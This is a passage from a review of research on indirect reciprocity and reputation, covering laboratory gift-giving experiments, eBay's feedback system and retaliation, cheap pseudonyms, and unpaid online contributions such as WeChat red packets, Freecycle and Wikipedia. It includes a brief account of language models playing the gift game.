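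Camera and Casari found that people preferred to punish selectively rather than punish everybody, as contagion does. Some ways of monitoring and punishing partners raised cooperation significantly. In Kamei's version, players could pay 1 point to take 3 from the partner they had just met, and giving rose to 50.2%. Givers punished refusers so heavily that refusing a giver earned about 22 points on average, compared with 25 for giving, but many players still refused. When Kamei removed the punishment stage and wrote the average penalties directly into the payoffs, giving was about 32 percentage points higher. People apparently respond much more to a loss they can see in advance than to one that depends on a partner's reaction.

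### A record of past gifts

Engelmann and Fischbacher (2009), in *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game*, credit Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski with the first experimental test of indirect reciprocity, in 2000. The test lasted only six rounds, and players knew how often a recipient had given and refused. Recipients who were helped had higher scores on average than those who were not, and players who seldom gave did so mainly when the recipient had a high score.

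In *Social Status and Group Norms*, Seinen and Schram studied a longer game with random pairs in large groups. Donors saw up to six of the recipient's latest decisions, and many responded to them. People gave very often when gifts were worth much more to the recipient than they cost the donor. However, the experimenters led players to believe that the group was twice its actual size. The same players could also meet again, so some may have given in the hope of a direct return.

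Records can also increase cooperation in the mutual version. Kamei describes a 2013 experiment by Dale Stahl in which players saw a coloured label, of the kind Kandori had proposed, based on their partner's past behaviour. Average cooperation more than doubled.

None of these results shows why people give to those with good records. A gift to a generous person may be a reward for generosity, but it also improves the giver's own record.

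### Giving to be seen and giving unseen

Engelmann and Fischbacher separated the two motives by hiding each player's score from donors for half of the experiment. In Zurich, 80 students played the one-way game for 80 rounds in groups of 16, with b = 15 points and c = 6. A player's score counted their gifts in their last five turns as donor. Everybody knew in which half each score was hidden, and a donor with a hidden score could not earn a reputation by giving.

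| | Recipient's score visible | Recipient's score hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Donor's score visible | 74% gave | 69% gave |
| Donor's score hidden | 37% gave | 32% gave |

People gave about twice as often when others could see their score, so reputation-building accounts for roughly half of the gifts. Donors also showed a taste for reciprocity. In all five sessions, those with hidden scores gave more often to recipients with higher scores, although they gained nothing by it. Reciprocity does not explain all the remaining gifts, because donors still gave 32% of the time when neither score was visible. Some of that giving is probably simple kindness.

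Donors with visible scores distinguished less between high-scoring and low-scoring recipients than donors with hidden scores did, because they were concerned about their own reputations. Critics of image scoring had predicted that people would protect their own scores in this way.

Players also learned how much reputation was worth building. After subtracting the cost of giving, a score of four gifts out of five brought an average of 2.42 points per round, compared with 1.92 for a perfect score and 1.39 for three out of five. Four was the most common visible score, and zero the most common hidden one. Players gave more when their visible score was below four and less when it was above four. These payoffs do not fit equilibria such as Takahashi's, in which all scores in use should bring the same payoff.

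The players differed greatly in their motives. Of the 80 players, 43 gave at least twice as often when their score was visible. Twenty of these never gave when it was hidden, and 12 of the 20 also showed no clear response to recipients' scores. Players who responded strongly to being seen but did not reward good scores earned 23% more than their session's average. Those who rewarded good scores and cared little about being seen earned 31% less.

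If people copied whoever earned most, they would stop rewarding generosity, which would remove an incentive to give. Engelmann and Fischbacher conclude that image scoring cannot explain why reciprocal people exist. They suggest that such people might do better if records showed whom a player had refused.

### Do people excuse justified refusals?

Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2005), in *Cooperation among strangers with limited information about reputation*, tested whether this additional context matters. They had 192 people, mostly undergraduates at Penn State University, play the one-way game for 14 rounds without meeting the same partner twice. A gift was worth $1.25 to the recipient and cost the giver $0.25 or $0.75. Some givers knew nothing about the recipient, and others saw what the recipient had done on their last turn as giver. A third group also saw the context, namely whether the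 recipient's partner on that turn had previously given or refused.

| What the giver could see | Recipient's last act | Giving when a gift cost $0.25 | Giving when a gift cost $0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | unknown | 75% | 19% |
| Last act | gave | 69% | 43% |
| Last act | refused | 58% | 30% |
| Last act and its context | gave | 90% | 60% |
| Last act and its context | refused | 57% | 31% |

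When gifts were expensive, each additional piece of information increased giving. When they were cheap, people who saw only the last act gave somewhat less than people who saw nothing, though Bolton and colleagues caution that this difference is uncertain. Context raised giving at both prices, almost entirely because people treated givers better, while they treated refusers about the same with or without it.

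Selfishness does not fully explain the giving in this experiment. People who gave more tended to earn less in every treatment, but later partners made up most of the loss. An additional gift lowered a player's earnings by about 9 cents on average, compared with 50 cents if nobody had rewarded it. Players also kept giving even though they knew when the game would end. Purely selfish and fully rational players would have given nothing in the last round and, expecting this, nothing in the earlier rounds either. However, in 10 of the 12 sessions people gave least in the final round.

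The evidence that people excuse justified refusals is weak. When gifts were cheap, 75% of givers helped someone who had refused a refuser, and 50% helped someone who had refused a giver. When gifts were expensive, the rates were 32% and 29%. Neither difference is statistically reliable, and the larger one rests on only 17 encounters, according to a recount by Gaudeul and colleagues.

People seem to care more about who received a gift. They gave to 91% of those who had given to a giver and to 80% of those who had given to a refuser. With expensive gifts, the rates were 66% and 49%. This pattern is closer to stern judging than to simple standing, but the comparison is only approximate because players saw a single past act and not a lasting reputation.

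Gaudeul and colleagues collected more data on this question with their 168 players in Göttingen. Each player decided whether to give in 11 rounds, without knowing which round would be the last. Nobody learned whether others had given to them until the end, so players could not react to their own good or bad luck. A gift was worth 25 points and cost 5 or 10. From the third round on, when players could see a partner's last act and its context, they gave at these rates:

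| Partner's last act | Giving when a gift cost 5 | Giving when a gift cost 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gave to someone who had given | 86% | 82% |
| Gave to someone who had refused | 85% | 69% |
| Refused someone who had given | 47% | 47% |
| Refused someone who had refused | 49% | 40% |

People thus punished refusers heavily but, on average, made no allowance for justified refusals. Individual players held opposing views, which they revealed in the last round by stating what they would do in response to each record. Sixteen of the 168 would refuse only someone who had refused a giver, and so excused justified refusals. Nineteen would refuse only someone who had refused a refuser. The two largest groups ignored whom the person had refused: 48 players would give to everyone, and 46 would refuse anyone who had refused.

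The players who excused justified refusals scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether people stop to question an intuitive but wrong answer. Following the chain from a partner to the partner's partner may be too much work for most players. This is consistent with Yamamoto and colleagues' finding that people judge justified refusals neither good nor bad. Gaudeul and colleagues nevertheless think their theory, in which context is central, explains earlier experimental results, including those of Bolton and colleagues and of *Reputation based cooperation*.

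The Göttingen rates also indicate what a player who cared only about money should have done. When gifts cost 5, giving to a giver instead of refusing raised the chance of receiving the next gift from 47% to 86%, which was worth almost 10 points. Giving to a refuser raised it from 49% to 85%, which was worth 9, so it paid to give to everybody. When gifts cost 10, the gains were about 9 and 7 points, so it paid to give to nobody. Giving to givers and refusing refusers was not the most profitable strategy at either price. Economists had found the same problem with first-order records. It arose here even though players could see the context, because most of them did not use that information.

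Communities can make such distinctions when they have an explicit rule. Bolton and colleagues cite Avner Greif's history of the Maghribi traders, eleventh-century Mediterranean merchants who wrote to each other about how their overseas agents behaved. They agreed never to employ an agent who had cheated one of them. If such an agent later traded on his own account, other agents could cheat him without losing their good name. Unlike the laboratory players, the traders did not have to work out from a bare record whether a refusal was justified.

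### Passing a gift on

How people treat a stranger also depends on how they themselves have been treated. In Bolton and colleagues' sessions without records and with expensive gifts, people gave 39% of the time if they had received a gift on their last turn as recipient and 12% of the time if they had not. Those who had received a gift may have been returning kindness to the group. But they also had more money and may have learned that the group was generous, which could explain the difference.

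Chuan and Zhang (2025), in *Pay it forward*, designed an online experiment with 403 people to rule out the effect of having more money. Three players are arranged in a row, and when one passes a one-dollar chip to the next, it becomes two chips. In the main versions, the first player can pass a chip to the second, who can then pass one to the third. A second player who receives a gift has three chips. In the control version, the second player starts with three chips and the first player makes no choice, so everyone has the same wealth as after a gift.

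| Second player's situation | Share who gave to the third player |
|---|---|
| Received a gift | 53–54% |
| Started with the same amount, without a gift | 45% |
| First player had refused to give | 23% |

A gift therefore increased giving by 8 to 9 percentage points beyond the effect of the money. The lower rate after a refusal is harder to interpret because these players had only one chip left. They may have kept it more to avoid ending up with nothing than to pass on unkindness.

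First players gave 39–40% of the time, less than the 45% among second players in the control version, even though the first players' gifts could lead to another gift and the second players' could not. Chuan and Zhang attribute this to a dislike of falling behind, because a second player who keeps the gift ends up with three dollars and the first player with two. In their model, however, this dislike adds little overall. The model fits the choices of 90% of the players when it includes altruism, reciprocity and dislike of inequality. It fits 88% without dislike of inequality, 70% without reciprocity and 30% without altruism.

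These responses are too weak to keep a norm going by themselves. If each recipient passes on a gift 54% of the time, a chain that has started contains about 2.2 gifts on average, and the chance of ten recipients in a row giving is about one in 500. Chuan and Zhang mention a chain of 900 cars at a Minnesota drive-through restaurant, where each customer paid for the next. A chain that long would be practically impossible at the rates in their experiment. The responses are also weaker than in Dilmé's model, where each refusal leads to about one more. In the experiment, players were only about 31 percentage points less likely to give after a refusal than after a gift, and that difference includes any effect of having less money.

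### When additional information lowers giving

Evidence of a partner's generosity can sharply reduce cooperation. In the main part of Kamei's experiment, players could donate to the British Red Cross before each round, and their partner saw the amount before deciding whether to cooperate. Cooperation fell from 42% to about 16%, although many economists and biologists would expect it to rise, since a costly donation is evidence of a generous character. In another version, players promised a percentage of the coming round's earnings, and cooperation was about 26%.

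Cooperation fell even when players had the option to punish. It was 50% with punishment alone, but about 36% when players could also make visible donations and 26% when they could make visible promises. In further sessions where nobody else could see the donations, cooperation did not differ significantly from the level without donations, so the decline came from the information rather than the act of donating.

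People who donated more were also more likely to cooperate, so the information was not misleading, but partners responded to it in ways that kept cooperation low. Generous donors often refused to cooperate with people who had donated less, perhaps because they expected a refusal. People who had donated little were no more likely to cooperate with generous donors, and may have anticipated their distrust. This does not fully explain the low cooperation, which also occurred between people who had donated equal amounts.

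Kamei told players that donors tended to cooperate, but cooperation remained low. Donations had a strong positive effect only when players could choose partners by their past donations. Generous people could then find each other, and low donors risked being left without a good partner. When partners were random and donations were visible, many pairs had donated unequal amounts and had no agreed rule about how to behave.

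The result needs more replication. Each version had only two sessions of 16 or 20 players, and players within a session influenced each other, so there were few independent observations. But the same decline appeared with both kinds of donation, with and without punishment. This decline and Bolton and colleagues' finding that a record of the last act did not help when gifts were cheap are evidence that more information does not always increase giving. A record helps when people know how to respond to it, and Stahl's labels described behaviour in the game itself, which is a much clearer guide than a donation to charity.

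### Language models as players

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had eight language models play the one-way game with partners they never met again, and varied whether recipients could publicly comment on how the giver had behaved. Without this gossip, six of the models never gave, and the other two gave 8% and 36% of the time. With it, the models' giving rates ranged from 60% to 100%. Giving fell sharply when the researchers replaced the comments with an unexplained 0 or 1. These results are weak evidence about people, because the models were told to maximise their own long-term payoff, while many human players give even when nobody can reward them. The models' training texts may also include the theory of these games, so the models may be repeating its predictions instead of testing them. Each result comes from only five runs. *The Reciprocity Gradient* avoided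 the problem of prior reading by using an agent that learned from its own payoffs, but the agent learned to give selectively only among opponents who already followed a fixed norm, so the study does not show how a group would come to adopt one.

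## Ratings, retaliation and disposable identities online

In a laboratory, the experimenter keeps the records, so they are accurate and each player has only one. Online traders write each other's records, and can open a new account if they dislike their record.

The best-studied site is the auction platform eBay. After each sale, buyer and seller could rate each other positive, neutral or negative and add a line of text. Listings showed the seller's net score, the number of people who had rated the seller positively minus the number who had rated them negatively. This score is close to a first-order record, but it is based on partners' opinions of what a trader did, and it weights those opinions equally regardless of the rater's experience.

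A sale differs from a gift because the buyer pays, but the two become similar once the seller has the money. Sending the goods as described then benefits the buyer at the seller's expense, and the seller gains nothing more from that sale by doing so. Buyers avoid badly rated sellers out of self-interest, so nobody has to excuse them for a justified refusal. Evidence from eBay therefore helps in judging whether a shared record keeps strangers honest, but is of little help in judging whether people would give something up for a stranger with a good record.

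### Starting again under a new name

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) asked how much cooperation survives when people can change names without penalty. In their model, members of a large population meet at random and play the mutual version of the game. Each sees the full history of the partner's current name. After every round, some players leave for good and newcomers replace them. Anyone may take a new name before a round, and others cannot tell a renamed player from a genuine newcomer. A community therefore cannot push anyone's future payoff below a newcomer's, as Wolitzky points out.

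In the running example (b = 3, c = 1), with a 90% chance of staying for another round, the two-label norm gives each player 20 over a lifetime if names are permanent. If players can change names freely and others give to newcomers, a player who never gives and changes names after every round gets 30, as much as a cheat who keeps changing partners. Perfect records don't prevent this, because the bad ones belong to names that nobody uses any more.

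The remedy is to make newcomers pay dues. When an established player meets a newcomer, the newcomer gives, but in a share d of rounds the established player refuses. In all other meetings both give. A player who breaks this rule saves c and must come back as a newcomer. In a round when dues apply, that loses them b if they meet an established player, who refuses them. It loses them c if they meet another newcomer, to whom they must now give. If δ is the chance of staying, a share δ of the population is established, so breaking the rule does not pay when

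δd[δb + (1 − δ)c] ≥ c.

In the example, d must be at least 0.40. A newcomer can then expect 0.93 in the first round and an established player 2.04 in every round. The gap of 1.11 equals c/δ, the same loss that an opening gift between new partners must impose. An opening gift wastes the whole amount, but established players collect part of the dues, so a newcomer's lifetime payoff is about 19.3, compared with 18.9 under the custom of opening gifts. Someone who refuses and changes names every round gains nothing, because they also get 19.3.

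In practice, the dues imposed on newcomers take many forms. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who sent goods to known buyers immediately but waited for a newcomer's cheque to clear. When people traded cards for the game Magic online, the trader without a reputation had to send cards first and hope the other would do the same.

### Why mistakes limit what a community can achieve

Dues seem unfair, since most newcomers have done nothing wrong. The community could instead charge newcomers only after a round in which somebody broke the rules. If nobody ever made a mistake, this threat would be enough to keep players to the rules, no newcomer would pay, and everyone would get 20. But suppose there are 1,000 players and one intended gift in a hundred fails. Only about one round in 23,000 would then pass without a failure, so newcomers would nearly always pay.

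Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population, no rule that raises the dues after rounds with many refusals and lowers them after rounds with few does appreciably better. As in Sugaya and Wolitzky's later theorem about anonymous groups, one more refusal goes almost unnoticed among many accidental ones, so it hardly affects how the community treats newcomers in the next round. Newcomers must therefore routinely do worse than established players, and the least wasteful way to arrange this is for established players to refuse them.

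The resulting cap depends on turnover. In Friedman and Resnick's game, where b is twice c, it is

1 − α/(2 − α)

of what full cooperation would bring, where α is the share of players who leave each round. If people stay for 100 rounds on average, the cap is 99.5%. It falls to 95% for stays of ten rounds and to 86% for stays of four. Free names thus do little harm in a settled community and much more in one where people come and go.

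Suspicion also does harm that the model leaves out. Friedman and Resnick retell a 1998 newspaper report about a girl who for months deceived an online group of some 400 parents of premature babies. Members then agreed to let a coordinator check that they were parents, and the suspicious atmosphere put off some newcomers.

### Fees and permanent names

A fee for each new name could replace the dues. In the running example, a fee that lowers a player's payoff by 1.11 is enough to deter refusals, and established players could then give to newcomers from the start. If the site shared the fees among existing members, no gifts would be lost. But people might stay just to collect the money, and short-term visitors would not earn their fee back.

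If the site kept the fees, it would exclude people who could not afford them. Suppose a rich player minds a fee only a hundredth as much as a poor player does. A fee high enough to deter the rich player would cost the poor player the equivalent of 111, but the poor player could gain at most 20 from the game.

Friedman and Resnick prefer to let people commit to one name. An intermediary issues each person at most one special name per community, and members refuse to deal with anyone who doesn't have one. People then can't escape a bad record by changing names, so the community can trust newcomers again.

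People don't have to reveal who they are, because the intermediary can certify a name without reading it. Friedman and Resnick compare the encryption method to an envelope with carbon paper inside. The applicant seals a slip with the chosen name in the envelope and signs the outside. The intermediary checks that this person has not applied before and adds its own signature, which the carbon paper copies onto the slip. The applicant can then show the signed slip to the community.

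Somebody still has to decide how large a community each name should cover. A name that covers a larger community makes a bad record harder to escape, but a person who sells both sex toys and children's toys may want a separate name for each.

### What a good record is worth

If newcomers to eBay have to accept lower prices until they build a reputation, an established seller should earn more for the same goods. Experienced sellers may also write better listings, so *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) tested this with a single seller, a postcard dealer with a net feedback score above 2,000. He put together 200 matched pairs of lots. One lot in each pair was randomly assigned to be sold under his own name, and the other under one of seven new names.

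Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more to the established name, or about $1.23 on a typical $15 lot, but the true premium could be anywhere from about zero to nearly 20%. Some of the premium may reflect buyers' own experience with the dealer rather than the public score. Of the bidders on the established name's lots, counted once per lot, 24% had rated the dealer before, compared with 11% for the new names.

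By a rough calculation, a premium of this size might be enough to keep a seller honest. A dealer who kept the money for one $15 lot, sent nothing and started again under a new name would lose that gain through lower prices on about twelve sales. The discount may well last that long, since the good ratings that the new names collected, at most 17 each, made no measurable difference to what buyers would pay. But a dishonest dealer could cheat several buyers before the first complaint appeared, and Resnick and colleagues do not claim to know whether the premium outweighs the gain from doing so.

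In a second experiment, the researchers bought lots from three of the new names and left one or two negative ratings on each, using invented buyers with no history. The three names then sold 14 of 35 lots, while similar names without negative ratings sold 16 of 35, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Buyers were ignoring useful information. In earlier eBay data, new sellers with one neutral or negative rating received another in 2.5% of their sales, while new sellers with none received one in 0.7%. Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers looked only at the net score on the listing, which was almost the same for both groups, and did not click through to the details. They cite a study that found complaints affected prices only after 2003, when eBay began displaying the percentage of negative ratings.

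### Why the ratings were so good

The closest thing to a gift on eBay is a rating, which takes the rater's time and mainly helps strangers who later deal with the same trader. In the 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007 that *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) analysed, about 70% of buyers and sellers left a rating, though purely selfish traders would not bother. Much of this was direct reciprocity. Sellers rated 87% of the buyers who had already rated them, compared with 51% of those who had not.

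Sellers also returned complaints. When both sides complained, the seller did so second in more than 85% of cases, and sellers who returned a negative rating typically did so within a day. *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study* (Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan, 2018) found that in electronics sales, sellers answered 37% of buyers' negative or neutral ratings in kind, but complained after 0.04% of positive ones.

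A seller's retaliation could hurt a buyer who complained, because most traders both bought and sold, and eBay combined their ratings from both roles in one score. It also gave the seller something to bargain with, since the two could agree to withdraw their ratings.

Retaliatory ratings made up less than 1.2% of the cases in which both sides left a rating. Retaliation could still matter, because if the threat of it deters negative ratings, it will seldom be carried out. Two thirds of the rated users had a perfect record. In a sample from the American site, only 1.4% of buyers' ratings were neutral, negative or later withdrawn, but Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate by Dellarocas and Wood that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with 21% of transactions.

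Evidence from other sites also suggests that fear of retaliation kept complaints down. On MercadoLivre, eBay's Brazilian market, ratings stayed hidden until 21 days after the sale, when it was too late to respond, and 18.7% of buyers' ratings were complaints. Slower post or less reliable sellers in Brazil may explain some of the difference from eBay. The freelance site RentACoder provides a cleaner comparison because it switched from open to hidden ratings in 2005. After the switch, the correlation between the two parties' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, although average ratings did not change significantly.

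### Removing the threat

Bolton and colleagues tested two fixes for eBay's rating system with 192 students in Cologne. The students bid for goods, and the winning bidder paid before the seller chose the quality. One fix was a blind system, in which neither side saw the other's rating before leaving their own. The other kept open ratings but added a second rating that only buyers could give, and sellers did not see it when they rated the buyer.

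| Rating system | Buyers who left a rating | Sellers who left a rating | Gains from trade, compared with open ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 80% | 60% | – |
| Blind | 68% | 34% | 16% higher, but possibly by chance |
| Open, with an extra rating by the buyer | 77% | 57% | 27% higher |

Blind ratings remove the threat of retaliation, but they also take away one reason to rate, because a trader can no longer prompt a good rating by giving one first. The extra rating kept that incentive. eBay introduced a version of it in 2007, with scores for things such as shipping speed. Sellers saw only the averages.

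Buyers used the new scores to make complaints they would not make openly. Of those who gave a seller the lowest average score, about 15% left a positive public rating for the same sale. They had good reason to avoid complaining publicly, because sellers retaliated against 47% of buyers who combined the lowest score with a public complaint, but against only 0.4% of those who combined it with public praise.

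In May 2008 eBay went further and stopped sellers from leaving negative or neutral ratings. *Upcoming Changes to Feedback* (2008), the company's notice, explains that buyers had been afraid to rate honestly, and that those who received bad ratings traded less afterwards. eBay also stopped allowing ratings to be withdrawn by mutual consent, and calculated the percentage of positive ratings from the past twelve months only, so that one bad sale would not count against a seller permanently.

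Buyers complained less often once it was safer to do so. Hui and colleagues report that negative ratings of sellers fell by 50%, low scores on the anonymous scale by 19% and disputes by 17%. The fall in negative ratings may exaggerate the improvement, because in the same month eBay began to delete complaints by suspended members and made buyers wait a week before complaining about many of its large sellers. The fall in disputes is probably a better guide, though it too was measured over time without an unaffected group of sellers for comparison.

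Researchers disagree about how the change worked. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, followed about 15,000 users and found that buyers became more satisfied but sellers were no more likely to quit. They conclude that sellers treated buyers better. Hui and colleagues attribute 49–77% of the improvement to bad sellers who left or lost business. They object that the sellers in the 2016 study had been active for a year before the change, and so were unlikely to quit, and point out that a bad seller can lose business without leaving. When they applied their own method to Klein and colleagues' data, they still put the share at 48–58%.

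The objection about the sample is strong, but the percentages depend on a simple accounting rule that attributes any fall in a poor seller's sales to the market, whatever caused it. Both channels probably mattered. In most gift-giving models partners meet at random, so a record can only change how people treat each other. Buyers on eBay choose their sellers, so a record can also steer trade away from the bad ones.

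One-sided ratings exposed sellers to a different threat. A buyer could pay for standard post, then demand overnight delivery and threaten a bad rating if the seller refused. eBay told sellers to report such buyers and said it would delete the ratings left by anyone it suspended. Because sellers could no longer punish dishonest raters themselves, they had to rely on eBay to judge which complaints were honest.

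## Unpaid contribution online: open source, Wikipedia and virtual gifts

eBay's ratings help people who pay for what they receive. Elsewhere online, people write software, answer strangers' questions, correct encyclopaedia articles and give away furniture without payment. Elder-Vass (2014), in *Commerce, community and digital gifts*, counts web pages, photographs, videos and advice among the digital gifts that anyone can use without paying or returning the favour. The gift-giving game describes only some of these gifts well, because many have no particular recipient.

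### A gift to one person and a contribution to everyone

The giver in the gift-giving game benefits one person and can refuse, whereas someone who contributes to a public good benefits everybody who uses it and cannot shut anyone out. Suppose a person spends three hours on an encyclopaedia article that saves 1,000 readers, including the writer, two minutes each. The readers gain about 33 hours in total, eleven times what the writer spent, but the writer gains only two minutes.

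In principle, repeated play can sustain such contributions. Suppose n people each write one article per round, and all of them stop for good as soon as anyone fails to write one. If each article costs its writer c and is worth v to each person, a contributor gets nv − c per round. Someone who stops gets (n − 1)v once and nothing afterwards. Contributing is at least as good when

δ ≥ (c − v)/[(n − 1)v],

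which is about 0.09 in the example. This is a much milder requirement than the one third that two partners need in the running example of the gift-giving game (b = 3, c = 1).

But the rule fails if even one person never contributes. In *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, Restivo and van de Rijt (2012) describe Wikipedia as produced by a small, extremely active core and consumed by a vast population of free riders. Its editors keep working anyway, so they cannot be following this rule.

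The theory of records applies only partly here. Editors cannot refuse to serve a particular free rider, so they lose the usual means of punishment, but observers also never have to decide whether a refusal was justified. A good record can still encourage contributions if it brings the contributor something that others can withhold, such as help, an award or a position of trust. In the condition δq ≥ c/b, where q is the chance that a partner sees the record, b is then the value of that private reward, not the benefit to readers.

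Some contributions are both gifts and public goods. An answer in a public forum helps the person who asked and everyone who finds it later. Other contributions involve less sacrifice than they seem to. When a programmer shares a tool they wrote for their own use, the only extra work they do for others is publishing it.

### Kollock's analysis of online cooperation

The sociologist Peter Kollock examined online gifts and public goods in 1999. Most early economic analysis of unpaid online work concerned software, but Benkler, in *Peer Production and Cooperation*, lists Kollock among those who saw open source as one case of online cooperation generally. Kollock and Smith (1994) had already asked how users of Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, coped with free riding when no outside authority could prevent it.

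Kollock argued that the internet dramatically changes the costs and benefits of cooperation. In the gift-giving game, lowering the cost of a gift, c, makes giving easier to sustain. In the running example, where a gift costs 1, even very patient players need to see each other's records in a third of encounters. If a gift cost 0.1, one encounter in thirty would be enough.

In *Internet gift economies*, Veale summarises the motives that Kollock identified. Contributors may expect help from the group in return, want a good reputation, enjoy having an effect, respond to somebody's need, or be attached to the group. The first two depend on what others know and how they respond, but the other three can lead people to give even if nobody keeps track of who contributes.

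Kollock reported evidence that active members of online communities get more answers, and get them faster, than unknown members. Indirect reciprocity would produce this pattern, but so would a tendency to reply to people who already attract attention. *Network Exchange Patterns in Online Communities* treats this tendency, which network researchers call preferential attachment, as separate from direct and indirect reciprocity. Wu and Korfiatis (2013) remarked that earlier researchers had often used reciprocity to explain online knowledge sharing, but had produced surprisingly little evidence that it was an established norm.

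Kollock also warned that making it easier to contribute does not guarantee cooperation. *Public Goods or Virtual Commons?* notes that managers in many organisations have learned this after setting up online discussion spaces and finding that staff did not necessarily share what they knew.

Under the Street Performer Protocol, which Veale describes, an author publishes a work in instalments and releases the next instalment only if donations reach a quota. Stephen King tried a version of this with his novel *The Plant*.

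A quota gives each reader little reason to pay when there are many readers. Suppose 10,000 readers each donate $1 with a probability of one half, and the quota is $5,000. One person's donation has less than a 1% chance of deciding the outcome, so a reader who values the next instalment at $5 can expect only about 4 cents of benefit from donating $1. One person's refusal goes almost unnoticed, as it does in Sugaya and Wolitzky's anonymous populations. Yet appeals can succeed without a threat to withhold anything. Veale reports that users of Blogger, a free blogging service, gave $10,622.71 within a week in 1999, enough for three new servers.

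### Cash gifts in chat groups

Members of a chat group on WeChat, China's largest social network, can send each other cash in "red packets", a digital version of the envelopes people give at the Lunar New Year. The sender chooses a total and a number of shares, and the first members to tap the packet get one share each. WeChat divides the money at random. Everyone in the group can see who received how much, and WeChat labels the person with the largest share the "luckiest draw".

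Red packets differ from the gifts in the models because the recipients together gain exactly the money the sender loses, so b equals c. If people send as much as they receive, the custom makes nobody richer. Its benefits must come from something else, such as fun or closer friendships.

It is hard to tell whether one gift causes another. Members of a group may all send packets because of a festival, or because they are all well off. *Gift Contagion in Online Groups* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2019) therefore used the random division of the money in each packet. If someone divides 10 yuan among five people, the first to tap gets a random amount between 0 and 4 yuan. Each later person gets between 0 and twice the average remaining share, and the last gets whatever is left. Everyone gets 2 yuan on average. The study compared people who had tapped in the same position on packets with the same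 total and number of shares, so that only luck determined who received more.

Their data cover 36 million packets in about 174,000 groups from October 2015 to February 2016. They measured responses to 1.5 million packets that each followed at least 24 hours without one, so that earlier gifts would not confuse the results. For each additional yuan received, people sent the following additional amounts to the group:

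| Recipients | Within 10 minutes | Within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.16 yuan | 0.19 yuan |
| During festivals | 0.19 yuan | 0.25 yuan |
| At other times | 0.12 yuan | 0.13 yuan |
| People with the largest share | 0.33 yuan | 0.40 yuan |
| People with smaller shares | 0.10 yuan | 0.16 yuan |

The differences between festivals and other times, and between the largest and smaller shares, are statistically reliable only for the first ten minutes. Over a day, the response was 0.19 yuan in groups of relatives, but the researchers found no reliable effect among classmates and co-workers.

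Luck affected whether people sent a packet more than it affected how much they put in it. About 19% of recipients sent one within a day, and receiving one more yuan raised that share by only 0.3 percentage points. Each of these few additional senders would have to send nearly 60 yuan to produce the average effect, so a minority of large senders probably accounts for much of that effect.

If the response is the same at every step, an additional yuan leads to about 0.23 yuan in further gifts before the effect dies out. That response alone cannot sustain these chains for long, and the same was true of the laboratory chains of people who passed on a gift. But the random division can be used to measure only the effect of receiving a larger share, and receiving any packet at all may have a stronger effect.

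Yuan and colleagues infer that groups expect the person with the luckiest draw to send the next packet, a norm that also helps to keep the packets coming. They matched people with the luckiest draw to others who had received the same amount in the same position from a packet with the same total and number of shares. Those with the luckiest draw sent 0.08 yuan more in the next packet, but not reliably more in the one after that.

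This norm requires very little information about the past. The label shows whose turn it is, and everyone can see whether that person sends the next packet. Nobody has to remember who gave last month or judge whether a refusal was justified. The label also creates a common expectation of who should act, which Bowles and Gintis's "missing choreographer" would otherwise have to supply.

Yuan and colleagues could not establish whether people were reciprocating or reducing an unfair difference between shares. They doubt that social pressure matters much, because the luckiest draw averaged only 1.16 yuan and people could avoid any obligation by not tapping. But small sums make it easy to comply, so slight pressure might be enough. People who disliked the norm may also have stopped tapping, which would leave mainly those who accepted it in the data. They also selected groups with at least three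 packets per member, so the results describe groups where the custom was already common.

In groups where more members were friends with each other, people sent more on average, but receiving a larger share of a gift by luck raised their chance of sending anything by less than it did in groups with fewer friendships. Perhaps close friends keep giving whether or not they have just been lucky.

*Online Red Packets* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2017), an earlier study of 61 million packets by the same team, found that men, older people and those with more friends in the group were more inclined to start an exchange, while women, younger people and those with fewer friends were more inclined to reciprocate. The team also reports that packets increased participation and strengthened relationships within groups. That conclusion is based on comparing similar users, not on a random division, so it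 is less certain than the later study's results on luck. In that study, receiving an additional 100 yuan led a recipient to add only 0.05 friends from the group within a week.

### Giving things away on Freecycle

Freecycle members give each other furniture, clothes, computers and even cars, and may not ask for anything in return. Robb Willer, Francis Flynn and Sonya Zak compared this community, which then had almost 9 million members, with Craigslist, where people sell similar things. Flynn (2012) reports that they surveyed more than 1,000 users of the two services and tracked the gifts Freecycle members gave during the following month.

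Freecycle members identified more strongly with their community than Craigslist users did. The more they valued what they had received, the more solidarity they felt, and this link was stronger on Freecycle than on Craigslist. Members who felt more solidarity were more likely to give something away in the next month. Flynn concludes that people value a gift partly because it seems to come from a special community, which makes them want to contribute to that community.

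This mechanism works even when members do not know who has given in the past. A member who received a sofa can feel loyal to the group and later give a bicycle to someone who has never given anything. Freecycle's gifts resemble the gifts that people passed on in the laboratory, but a lasting attachment to the group could keep people giving for longer than gratitude for a single gift would.

The evidence for causation is weaker than in the red-packet study because people choose which service to use. Generous people may prefer Freecycle, feel at home there and give more, even if receiving gifts changes nothing. The researchers recorded gifts after the survey, so those gifts cannot have caused the answers, but a person's lasting character could have caused both the answers and the gifts.

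Freecycle may have succeeded partly because its members lose little by giving. Someone who no longer needs a cot gives up only the time it takes to hand it over, and may even save a trip to the dump. In that case c is close to zero or negative, and the giver needs little further reason to give. Flynn nevertheless stresses that a new community must persuade enough people to give before any solidarity can develop. The model of competing norms has a similar barrier, since a share c/b of the population must start giving by mistake before others want to join in.

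### Awards for Wikipedia editors

Wikipedia keeps a public history of every edit, so a contributor's record is far more complete than an eBay seller's. The benefit of a good record is less clear. Other editors can thank a contributor for their work by posting a picture called a "barnstar" on the contributor's page.

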